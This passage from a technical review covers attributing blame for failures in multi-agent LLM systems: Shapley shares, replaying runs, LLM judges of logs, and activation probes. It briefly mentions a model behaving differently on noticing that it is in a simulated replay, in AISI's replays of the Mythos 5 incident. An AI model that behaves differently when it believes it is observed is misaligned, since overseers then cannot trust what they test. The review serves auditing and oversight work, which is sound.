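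We can estimate the planner's blameworthiness with made-up numbers. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 orders qualify for a refund and the reader gets all of these right, but it misreads 20 of the other 100 as eligible. The planner then sees 920 summaries that present the order as eligible, and 20 of them are wrong. If the planner proposes a refund based on such a summary, the probability of an undue refund is 20/920 × 0.5, or about 0.01. If it declines, the probability is zero. The planner's blameworthiness is therefore at most about 0.01, though its Shapley share is 0.29.

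But the relevant beliefs may be those the planner should have had, as with the doctor who did not know about a side effect. If the shop had told the planner to open every order record, we would use the beliefs it would have formed by doing so. It would have known that the order did not qualify, and its proposal would have raised the probability of an undue refund from 0 to 0.5. Assuming this duty makes the planner about fifty times as blameworthy, before any reduction for cost.

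Decomposing effects can refine such a judgement. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician in their example could be expected to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would react. If the part of the effect that passed through the AI is left out, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

Intention is a separate matter. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is roughly that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted if the action had not affected it. A man who bombs a restaurant table to kill his cousin intends that death. He does not intend the death of the cousin's companion if he would have planted the bomb even if it had no effect on whether the companion died. To apply this definition, we need to know what the agent values and assume that it chooses the best action by those values.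 Neither is easy to establish for a language model, so a claim that a component intended a refund needs evidence of the kind discussed in the section on recorded reasoning.

Judging components one at a time can assign each of them almost no blame for an outcome they caused together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, and all 100 do. None of them could have expected to change the outcome alone, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0, even though together they wiped out the fish.

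The five reviewers can have the same problem. One reviewer's vote changes the outcome only when exactly two of the other four approve. If each reviewer expects the others to approve independently with probability 0.95, the probability of this is 6 × 0.95² × 0.05², or about 0.014. The five scores then add up to only about 0.07.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first. They compare the expected situation with those the group could have brought about by coordinating, then reduce the resulting score according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. The fishermen's blame as a group is high if they could easily have agreed on limits, but low if they have no common language. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. Five interchangeable reviewers who could easily have coordinated would have a group score close to 1,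 or about 0.2 each.

This account fits agent systems imperfectly because it allows only one action per agent, and because software components usually can't arrange to coordinate. The operator can coordinate them, for example by making the reviewers check different things, so an analysis that includes only the components may leave out the party with the most power to prevent the outcome.

### How people assign responsibility

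Readers of an incident report will have their own ideas of responsibility, and these don't match any single formula. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived too late. The human knew about road closures, and the AI had information about traffic. At one point in each journey, the human decided who would drive the rest of the way. Participants then rated the human's and the AI's responsibility from 0 to 100.

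The journeys came in pairs that looked identical, except that the opposite decision would have led to success in one and failure in the other. Participants held the human more responsible when the opposite decision would have led to success, but only by about 6 points on average (95% interval −1 to 14). They also held the human more responsible when the decision had been wrong given what the human knew at the time, but this made no difference to how responsible they held the AI.

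Tsirtsis and colleagues compared the average ratings with two models. One combined how expected the opposite decision was with whether that decision would have succeeded. The other used only how long each party had driven.

| Correlation with average ratings | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations and alternatives | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Time spent driving | 0.38 | 0.96 |

Participants seemed to judge the human by what else could have happened and the AI by how much it had done. The finding about the AI is tentative because there were only 16 journeys and the AI's ratings varied little. The averages also hide large differences between participants. Driving time alone predicted the average ratings of the human poorly, but it was the best of six models for 21 of the 50 participants' ratings of the human, while the full model was the best for only 3.

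Overall, participants held the human more responsible than the AI. So if the checker in the refund system were an employee, readers might blame that person more than the software, whatever the calculated shares. An investigator who publishes a share of 0.37 for the checker should list the baseline and the components next to it, and explain that the share measures an effect on the chance of a refund.

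## Re-running the system with one step changed

The Shapley shares for the refund depend on error rates that the example simply states. In a real system, the investigator has to estimate such rates by running the system again:

1. Restore the run to its exact state just before one step.
2. Change that step, or let the component make its decision again.
3. Let every later step run live until there is an outcome.
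4. Repeat this many times and count how often the bad outcome occurs.
5. Compare that rate with the original run, or with re-runs that leave the step as it was.

Because each re-run draws new noise, the result describes an intervention, not a counterfactual.

The later steps have to run live for the change to have any effect. If an investigator corrected the reader's summary but took the proposal and the approval from the record, the system would pay the refund every time.

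### Restoring the state before a step

To re-run a step, an investigator needs both the text the component had in front of it and the state of the world it was acting on. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that saves the two together each time the model is about to make a decision. The tool was designed to let agents back out of their own mistakes, but attribution has the same requirements. To return to an earlier point, it reuses the logged outputs and tool results instead of generating them again, and restores the files in the agent's working folder. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

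Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, recommend logging the full context given to the model, its output, the action the software extracted from that output, the tool's result, and any retries or blocked actions. They point out that a random seed controls only the sampling of tokens, so a database row or web page may have changed since the original run even if the seed is the same.

Recording all this takes little time or storage. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves the input, output, model version and sampling settings whenever an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route. An investigator can then choose which of these points run live and which return their recorded output. Recording took 23 microseconds per point and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage.

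Chawla and Koul tested the tool on six small incidents, including one in which a refund tool had used the order number as the amount to pay. In all six, tests built from the recordings failed with the faulty tool and passed with the repaired one. The models were simulated, so the results don't show how well the method works with a live model. A recording can also miss information that a step looked up itself rather than received as input, such as the time. In their survey of agent costs and benefits, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) note that a text history alone can't reconstruct such hidden state.

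### Why hosted models don't repeat themselves

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but hosted models often produce different text.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how servers group requests. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single customer can control or see.

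The resulting differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost tied. The model then generates the rest of the text from a different beginning. Thinking Machines sent one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

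When Thinking Machines changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time to process a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. Only the server's operator can make this change.

An investigator doesn't need exact repetition to estimate how often something happens. But three precautions follow from all this:

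- **Check the restored state.** Re-run the step unchanged and count how often the model chooses the recorded action. Shah reports this match rate instead of assuming that a replay is exact. He observed exact repetition from a model on a local machine that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.
- **Keep the original temperature.** Lowering it to 0 to get tidier results would test a different system. A planner that proposes a refund 90% of the time might then propose one every time.
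- **Use the same model version.** If the provider has replaced the model, the re-runs describe the new one.

Rounding matters most for close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it significantly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but has a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1.

### Tools with real side effects

If the payment tool is live, 20 re-runs from the checker's decision will pay about 10 more refunds. Many systems reject duplicate requests to prevent repeated payments, but this can fail here. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restored agents word their tool calls differently, so the duplicate check treats them as new. To prevent this, it uses a second model to compare the meaning of the calls and decide, at each irreversible call, whether the agent is repeating an old action or starting a new branch.

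For attribution, disconnecting the real tool is safer. An investigator can return the recorded results instead, but only while the agent makes the same requests as in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit rule for requests that match nothing in the record, and for resetting any simulated data between attempts. For the refund system, a copy of the order database from the day of the run and a dummy payment service that always returns "paid" would be enough.

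Shah's demonstrations use only substitute tools of this kind, and he excludes tools with real side effects from the scope of his method. However, a model that notices the simulation may behave differently. This was the difficulty with AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident.

### Making the same decision again

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, can draw a decision again (resampling), force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from a given step on. It uses resampling for attribution. For each step, the tool keeps everything before it, resamples the decision and runs the system forward a set number of times. The step's score is the difference between the original outcome and the rate of bad outcomes in the re-runs.

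In the original refund run, the system paid, so the starting point is 1:

| Step resampled | Chance of a refund | Drop from 1 | Extra drop compared with starting one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Planner | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Checker | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The largest drop suggests that the reader was responsible, but it may partly reflect the planner and the checker, because re-running from the reader's step also resamples their decisions. Suppose another component had greeted the customer before the reader acted. Re-running from the greeting would also reduce the chance of a refund to 0.13, although the greeting had no influence on the refund.

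Shah therefore uses a *point-of-commitment rule*, which selects the latest step whose drop is statistically distinguishable from zero. This is the last step at which a new decision still helps. In the refund run, that step is the checker's approval.

The rule avoids blaming the greeting, but it favours late steps, even unimportant ones. If the payment service failed at random 2% of the time, about 20 of 1,000 re-runs from the payment step would end without a refund. That is enough to distinguish the drop from zero, so the rule would select the payment service. With only 20 re-runs, it would probably still select the checker. Requiring a minimum size for the drop would make the answer depend less on the number of re-runs.

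The last column of the table separates the steps more usefully. Resampling the planner as well as the checker lowers the chance of a refund by only another 0.05, because the planner nearly always proposes a refund after a wrong summary. Resampling the reader too lowers it by another 0.32. These two drops and the checker's are the amounts the three components added in the first of the six orders used for the Shapley value.

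### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

A run with 50 steps has about 10¹⁵ sets of steps, so nobody can test them all. Shah estimates the Shapley value from a sample of orders:

1. Put the steps in a random order.
2. Hold them to their recorded actions one at a time, in that order. After each addition, re-run the system several times while resampling all the other steps.
3. Credit the change in the rate of bad outcomes to the step just added.
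4. Do the same with the order reversed, so that a step added early the first time is added late the second time.
5. Repeat with new random orders and average each step's credits.

If the same set of steps comes up twice, the tool estimates its rate again. Reusing the first estimate would make the results look more certain than they are.

Shah tested the method on a small artificial system in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. They added up to 0.909, compared with a true total of 0.91.

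That total fits a system in which each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The exact shares would then be 0.455 each, so the estimates are close. The match between the totals is less informative than it looks, because the credits within any order always add up to the whole change. Resampling one step at a time in such a system would give drops of 0.91 and 0.70, which together far exceed the total, and Shah's single-step method did overcount in this way.

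In another artificial system, where the second of three steps decided the outcome, the point-of-commitment rule selected the right step. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are known, but not how often the tool finds the right step in a real agent. In a real agent, holding an action fixed can also make the steps contradict each other. For example, if the reader step is resampled and looks up a different order, the recorded refund request will still name the original one.

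### How many re-runs are enough

Suppose an investigator re-runs the refund system 20 times from each of two steps, and gets 9 refunds from the planner's step and 10 from the checker's. Shah's tool uses Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. Here the 95% intervals are 0.26 to 0.66 for the planner and 0.30 to 0.70 for the checker. They overlap almost completely, so the investigator can't tell which step has the larger effect.

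The investigator would need about 1,600 re-runs from each step to have an 80% chance of detecting the true difference between 0.45 and 0.50. But 20 re-runs are enough to show that a new decision by the checker often prevents the refund, because even the top of the checker's interval is well below 1. The number needed therefore depends on whether the investigator wants to rank the steps or only to find out whether a step still mattered.

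Early steps cost the most to test, because everything after them has to run again. With K re-runs from each of n steps, the total number of steps to run is

K × n × (n + 1) / 2

Re-running the refund system 20 times from each of its three deciding components takes at most 120 model calls. Doing the same from every step of a 50-step run takes 25,500 calls, or about seven hours if they run one after another at one second per step. Estimating Shapley values can require much more computation. Sampling 100 orderings of the 50 steps, with 20 re-runs after each step is added, would take 100,000 re-runs of the system.

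Shah's tool stops when it reaches a set budget, but he gives no figures for what an analysis costs. An investigator with limited money could re-run the system a few times from each step, then spend the remaining money on re-runs where the rate of bad outcomes changes sharply.

### Substituting a corrected step

Resampling can't test a correction that the component would almost never produce by itself. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a second model, DeepSeek-R1, write the correction. This model receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution to the task. Starting with the first step, it writes a corrected action that should fix the local error without giving away the whole solution, and the system runs forward from there. The decisive error is the first step whose correction turns failure into success, so each step's score is yes or no.

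Zhang and colleagues also start from successful runs. They corrupt one step and run the system forward, and if it now fails, they label the corrupted step as the decisive error. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems, on tasks in programming, mathematics and general assistance.

They trained a small model, AgenTracer-8B, on these runs to identify the responsible component and step from a log, without re-running the system. The table shows its accuracy when it isn't given the correct solution. Who&When is the older benchmark of output-only logs described in the section on records. The last three test sets contain runs that Zhang and colleagues held back from training.

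| Test set | Component accuracy | Step accuracy | Best step accuracy of any other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | 64% | 21% | 19% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | 64% | 37% | 39% |
| Own runs, programming | 72% | 19% | 14% |
| Own runs, mathematics | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Own runs, general tasks | 51% | 36% | 30% |

The model's lead over the others in step accuracy was larger on its own kind of data than on Who&When, which people had labeled. It led by a single run on the first Who&When set, which has only 58 runs, and came second on the other. The other models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

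One weakness of the labels is that the published procedure runs each corrected version only once, although later steps may involve chance. In the refund system with a greeting, replacing the greeting and running everything again would avoid the refund 87% of the time. In those cases, the procedure would label the greeting as the decisive error and never test the reader. In the system without a greeting, it would correct the summary first and select the reader 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, the system would still pay the refund and the procedure would move on to the planner.

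### Trying small repairs

In *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes three slightly edited versions of every step except the last. The method substitutes each version, works out what happens afterwards and checks the result. A step's *causal responsibility score* is 1 if at least one of the three versions turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise, so several steps in a run can score 1. If more than one edit works at a step, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

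| Test set | Tasks | Failed runs repaired | How they checked the repairs | Total model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 173 of 330 (52%) | A model predicted the outcome | $31.56 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 201 of 488 (41%) | They ran the program's tests | $9.72 |
| SealQA Hard | Questions that need web searches | 32 of 146 (22%) | A model judged the outcome | $16.36 |
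| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions that need browsing | 149 of 335 (44%) | A model judged the outcome | $27.05 |

The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but only the 201 repairs of Python programs are clearly based on running something again. The counts for that test set are also inconsistent, since 523 successes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 problems listed. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of the two browsing sets by hand. Of the repairs they could judge, 91% were genuine on SealQA Hard and 86% on MedBrowseComp.

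The model that proposes the repairs also receives the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of successful proposals fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and by 6 points on MedBrowseComp, but rose by 6 points on the Python programs. At least some of the repairs on web questions may therefore work by steering the agent towards an answer it could not otherwise have found.

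The whole project cost about $130 in model usage, including $45 for additional experiments. Bonagiri and colleagues put the average cost of a successful repair at $0.05 to $0.15. The totals in the table include the cost of the original runs, and dividing each total by the number of repairs gives between $0.05 for the Python programs and $0.51 for SealQA Hard. Long runs with expensive tools would cost more because the method tests almost every step.

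### A repair does not establish fault

A successful repair shows that a different action at that step could have saved the run, but not that the original action was wrong. In the refund run, having the planner decline would count as a repair, although its proposal was reasonable given the summary. The repair works because whoever wrote it knew that the order didn't qualify.

Later steps are especially easy to repair this way. The last component can always replace a false answer it receives with the true one, if someone supplies it. On the Python programs, a simpler method, prompting the model to criticise and rewrite its whole answer, repaired 80% of failures, about twice as many as CausalFlow, without locating a faulty step.

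Chance can also make a repair look successful. Suppose we tried three "repairs" at each step of the refund run that were no better than the component's usual behaviour. At least one of the three would avoid the refund with these probabilities:

- Reader: 1 − 0.13³ ≈ 0.998
- Planner: 1 − 0.45³ ≈ 0.91
- Checker: 1 − 0.50³ ≈ 0.88

All three components would usually get a score of 1. More attempts would push the scores closer to 1, so "at least one success" is a poor measure when later steps involve chance. It would be better to run the repaired step and the resampled step equally often and compare their refund rates. A corrected summary leads to a refund in 5% of re-runs and a resampled one in 13%, so the correction itself lowers the refund rate by 8 percentage points.

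Bonagiri and colleagues report a "precision" of 68–84% for their scores. This doesn't show whether the selected steps were at fault, because they count a selected step as correct if some repair of it succeeded, and the method selects steps by the same criterion. Taken literally, this definition would make the precision 100%, and they don't explain why their figures are lower.

A failed repair is also weak evidence that the step did not cause the failure. The model may not have produced the right correction, the information it needed may have been unavailable, or a later error may have spoiled the result.

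### Re-runs as a check on a reader's guess

Chen and colleagues used re-runs more sparingly in TraceElephant, their benchmark with full traces and runnable systems. GPT-4o first read the trace and proposed up to three suspect steps, along with what each should have produced. The method then replayed the run up to each suspect step and edited that step's input to steer the component away from the supposed mistake. It checked only the next three steps, to see whether they met the expectation and whether the old problem returned.

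This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and component accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. With 220 failed runs, the gain in step accuracy corresponds to about seven runs. Without the correct answer to the task, step accuracy rose less, from 26.1% to 27.6%.

The small gain doesn't mean re-running is of little use in general, because this method could choose only among steps the model had already identified as possible causes, and it never followed a re-run to its outcome. Chen and colleagues stopped the re-runs early because many failures came from flaws in the system's design that correcting one step might not overcome, and because longer re-runs brought in more unrelated variation. They say the test checks a step's local responsibility and doesn't prove that correcting the step would have saved the run.

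## Language models as readers of the log

Re-running a system is slow and expensive, and often impossible because a tool or a model has changed since the failure. A cheaper method is to give the log to a language model and ask which component and which step caused the failure. Researchers call a model in this role a *judge*. Chen and colleagues re-ran their systems, but still used a judge to choose which steps to test.

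### Who&When and its labelling rule

Most research on judges uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failure logs from 127 agent systems. Captain-Agent's automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the logs, and Magentic-One's fixed team produced the other 58. Chen and colleagues count an average of about 10 model calls in a Captain-Agent log and about 29 in a Magentic-One log.

Experts read each log and labelled one responsible component and one decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) explain in *BLADE* that this definition assumes the earlier steps stay the same and the later ones adjust to the correction. The experts therefore had to judge how a run that never took place would have ended.

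*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these logs. The task was to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table. At step 16, another agent misread it, omitting the film in tenth place and including the eleventh. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six. The benchmark labels step 16 as the decisive error, since the table was correct and the final answer only repeated the wrong count.

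### One run with two correct answers

In the refund run, the reader is at fault under Who&When's rule if the planner would have declined the refund after a correct summary. Under TraceElephant's rule, which assigns fault to a later component that should have caught the mistake, the checker is at fault if its job was to confirm that orders qualify. A judge that named the reader would then be right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant, so its score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule the benchmark uses.

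TraceElephant's rule also has a formal version, which defines the decisive step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. The refund system could have avoided the payment until the checker approved it, so the formal version always identifies the checker's approval as the decisive step. But if the checker's only job was to look for duplicate requests, it wasn't responsible for catching the reader's error, and the version based on duties would identify an earlier step.

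Experts can disagree widely about which steps caused a failure when they have no shared rule for deciding. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked three experts to mark every step that had helped cause the failure in 289 runs, without telling them what should count. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one person may fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable plan.

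Earlier benchmarks accepted only a single label, and In and colleagues conclude that judges did badly for this reason, not because they lacked ability. That conclusion seems too strong. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the missing rule, and accepting several answers raises any judge's score. In a nine-step log, a random guess is right 11% of the time if one step counts as correct and 33% of the time if three do.

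### Three ways to read a log

Researchers usually compare three methods:

- *All at once:* the judge reads the whole log in one request and names a component and a step.
- *Step by step:* the judge sees the log up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on, and stops at the first step it considers decisive.
- *Binary search:* the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

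The three ways of reading a log differ greatly in how many requests and tokens they use. Suppose a log has 29 steps of 1,000 tokens each. Reading it all at once takes one request and 29,000 tokens. Reading step by step takes up to 29 requests and 435,000 tokens, because each request repeats all the earlier steps. Binary search takes about five requests and roughly 58,000 tokens, if each request includes only the steps that could still contain the error.

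A judge that reads step by step has to decide before it sees what happened next, so it may stop at a mistake that the agents later corrected. A judge that uses binary search can't recover from choosing the wrong half of the log. If it picks the correct half 80% of the time, it gets five choices in a row right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

The main weakness of reading all at once is precision. Deng and colleagues ran all three methods on Who&When with three recent models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max). The table gives the range across those models, along with Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on full traces. None of these judges received the correct answer to the task.

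| Step accuracy | All at once | Step by step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 12.5% | 9.1% |
| Who&When, three recent models | 14.7–17.9% | 22.3–27.2% | 31.5–37.5% |
| The same, allowing an error of one step | 46.2–46.7% | 41.3–41.8% | 44.6–49.5% |

Binary search came last with GPT-4o and first with the newer models, so no method is best in general. The last row suggests that the methods are closer than their exact scores imply. When judges read the log all at once, nearly 30% of their answers were off by exactly one step. They may have miscounted, because they had to work out the step number themselves, whereas the other two methods keep track of the position for the judge.

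How much an error in the predicted step matters depends on the length of the log. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that on the short Who&When logs, most of a 7-billion-parameter model's predictions fell within five steps of the labeled step. The paper calls this relatively high accuracy, but always choosing the middle step of a nine-step log would never miss by more than four steps. On the long logs, many predictions missed by more than 30 steps, which would send a developer to the wrong part of the run.

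Some newer methods combine these approaches. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the judge identify a range of steps, then choose one within it, and reports gains of up to 24.27% in step accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a judge that could open individual steps on demand reached 26.1%, compared with 22.7% for one that read all the steps at once. *Fine-MFA* (2026) extends this kind of test to 270 failed runs of agents that work with images, and lets models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 look up records and pictures as needed.

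### How accurate current judges are

In 2025, the best accuracies on Who&When were 53.5% for the component and 14.2% for the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models. Every accuracy it reports is a multiple of 1/63 for the short logs and 1/28 for the long ones, so the test set almost certainly had 63 short logs and 28 long ones. That is about half of each set, and the study probably used the rest for the training described below. The intervals in the table assume those counts.

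| Model | Short logs: correct step | 95% interval | Long logs: correct step | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 of 63 (52.4%) | 40–64% | 10 of 28 (35.7%) | 21–54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 of 63 (50.8%) | 39–63% | 7 of 28 (25.0%) | 13–43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 63 (50.8%) | 39–63% | 10 of 28 (35.7%) | 21–54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 of 63 (46.0%) | 34–58% | 11 of 28 (39.3%) | 24–58% |
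| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 of 63 (42.9%) | 31–55% | 8 of 28 (28.6%) | 15–47% |

Judges have clearly improved since 2025, but these results aren't enough to rank the models. GPT-5.6 Terra leads by one log on the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 leads by one on the long logs. The scores also depend on the set-up, and another method might have raised or lowered them. Zheng and colleagues call their method direct prompting, but the smaller models' scores in the same comparison match those models' step-by-step results, so the large models probably read the logs step by step too.

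The component is easier to find than the step. On the long logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right component in 23 of 28 cases but the right step in only 10. A coordinating model may act a dozen times in one run, so naming it correctly can still leave many steps to check.

No judge can be expected to reach 100% on this benchmark, because the logs leave out what each component received. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a judge's explanation is sound. METR's AI analysts sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

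### Why planted errors are easier to find

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failure deliberately, as Zhang and colleagues did for some of their training runs. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. The researchers inject an error into a successful run and, according to *ReCast* (2026), keep the run only if it then fails.

Judges score far higher on these runs. Using the same three models and reading methods on both datasets, Deng and colleagues measured step accuracies of 64–72% on 300 text runs and 15–38% on Who&When. But planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

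In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a classifier that scores each step from its words alone, without the task or any other step, so it can't check a claim against earlier evidence. They trained it on the written reasoning in two of the benchmark's agent systems and tested it on other tasks. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of smolagents. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found 58.8% of the errors in ALFAgent.

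An even simpler clue in the ALFAgent runs is that the agent's written reasoning stops after the injected error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning, whatever its content, gives the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs.

To test whether judges use this clue, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9, so neither depended on the clue much. But small models they had trained on the benchmark's labels, which had scored nearly 100%, fell by 31 to 99 points. These models had learned to find where the reasoning stops, which would not help someone investigate a real failure.

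Planted errors still have some value. Xu and Gao note that an error may be identifiable from the step alone because the mistake is plain in its text, which a careful human would also notice. But a high score on runs with planted errors doesn't show that a judge can compare a step with the rest of the log, and a judge trained on these runs needs to be tested on natural failures.

### Looking inside the judge

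Zheng and colleagues also examined whether a judge that gives the wrong answer can still contain the information needed for the right one. They trained linear probes on the activations of seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Each probe uses activations from one layer of the model, recorded at the last token of every step as the model reads a log. The probe learns from the training logs to give the labelled step a high score and the other steps low scores. Its prediction for a new log is the step with the highest score.

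For Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 30 of the 63 short logs (47.6%, with a 95% interval of 36–60%). The best of three prompting methods found it in 9 (14.3%, interval 8–25%), close to the 11% or so expected from random guessing on logs of about nine steps. The probe beat the best prompting method for every model on both sets of logs, though the individual differences on the long logs are uncertain because there are only 28 long logs.

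Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They then tried to close it with an intervention called *grafting*, which acts on the model's *attention heads*. An attention head is a small part of the model that determines how much each token draws on the ones before it. Grafting has four stages:

1. **Find the locators.** When the model is about to answer, each head spreads its attention over the log. The researchers select up to five heads whose attention most often peaks at the labelled step in the training logs.
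2. **Find the writers.** They select up to five heads that contribute most to the step number the model gives, whether or not it is correct.
3. **Take a vote.** On a new log, each locator votes for the step to which it pays most attention, and the step with the most votes wins.
4. **Change the answer.** The researchers push the writers towards the number of the winning step.

The last stage adds a vector to each writer's output z:

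new z = z + β × (size of the layer's full output / size of v) × v

Here v is the direction that makes the winning step number more likely, and β sets the strength of the push along v. The fraction scales this push to the size of the layer's normal output.

| Step accuracy | Short logs, seven models | Short logs, Qwen 7B | Long logs, seven models | Long logs, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 11–24% | 14% | 4–18% | 7% |
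| Probe | 37–48% | 48% | 18–29% | 29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 30% | 11–29% | 11% |

Grafting had higher step accuracy than the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and log set, but the best prompt had higher component accuracy in three of them. The study's text and table give different values for a few of the prompting scores. For Qwen 1.5B on the short logs, for example, the best prompting score is 15.87% in the text and 20.63% in the table, but the probe and grafting both score higher than either figure.

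### Does the model know the answer?

A probe's success shows only that the activations contain information that helps identify the labelled step. The model may not have determined which step caused the failure.

The comparison with prompting is uneven because the probe learned from labelled examples, while the prompted model had only a description of the task. Part of what the probe learned may be the labelling rule. As the refund run shows, a judge that interprets every step correctly can still give an answer that differs from the label if it applies a different rule.

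The probe may also rely on simple clues, such as the words in a step or its position in the log, which both leave traces in the activations. Position alone can be useful because, as Chen and colleagues found, decisive steps in Magentic-One runs are concentrated near the beginning. *StepFinder* (2026), a trained method for the same benchmark, uses position to give more weight to early steps. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their probes with classifiers given only the words or only the position, so their results don't show whether the probes rely on these clues or on an understanding of the failure.

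The probe also could not have used later events, because these models read from left to right and the activations at the end of a step contain nothing about what happened afterwards. The probe therefore could not detect at that point whether a later component corrected the mistake, and so whether the mistake was decisive.

The reported accuracies may also be somewhat too high. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe at two places in every layer, so a 28-layer model like Qwen 7B has 56 probes. They don't explain how they chose which one to report. With 63 test logs, chance alone moves each probe's score by about 6 percentage points. If they chose the probe that scored best on the test logs, part of its score is luck. Luck is unlikely to explain Qwen 7B's whole 33-point gap on the short logs, but it could explain much of a smaller gap.

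Xu and Gao made a more careful comparison on another benchmark, AFTraj, which mixes planted errors with natural failures. They trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations and a word classifier on the same runs, then tested both on new tasks.

| Correct step | 108 planted errors | 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current step only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% |
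| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9% | 54.5% |

Of these methods, the probe did best on planted errors, with the word classifier close behind. On natural failures, both did far worse than the prompted models. The type of task may explain part of the difference, since every coding failure in this test was planted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of task. Who&When contains natural failures, so planted clues can't explain Zheng and colleagues' results, but a control with a word classifier is just as necessary there.

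Grafting is weaker evidence than it seems. Although it changes the model's own answer, its locators also come from labelled examples, and pushing the writers hard enough would make the model repeat any step number, right or wrong. An improvement therefore shows that the locators' vote is more accurate than the model's usual answer, but not how the vote came about. Attention heads often focus on the beginning of a text whatever it contains, so a head could qualify as a locator only because many decisive errors come early.

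Researchers could further test for hidden knowledge by training word and position classifiers on the same logs as the probes, and by giving the prompted model the same labelled examples. If the probes still performed better, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

An investigator who only wants to find the faulty step has little reason to wait for the answer. The best probe found it in 30 of the 63 short logs, while GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 33 when prompted, without training on labelled failures.

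## Inferring causes from the log's structure

A judge reads a log mainly as text. When nobody can re-run the system, an investigator can also work out from the log which steps depended on which, and follow the error along those links. Engineers developed methods of this kind for systems such as pacemakers, where every component has a written specification.

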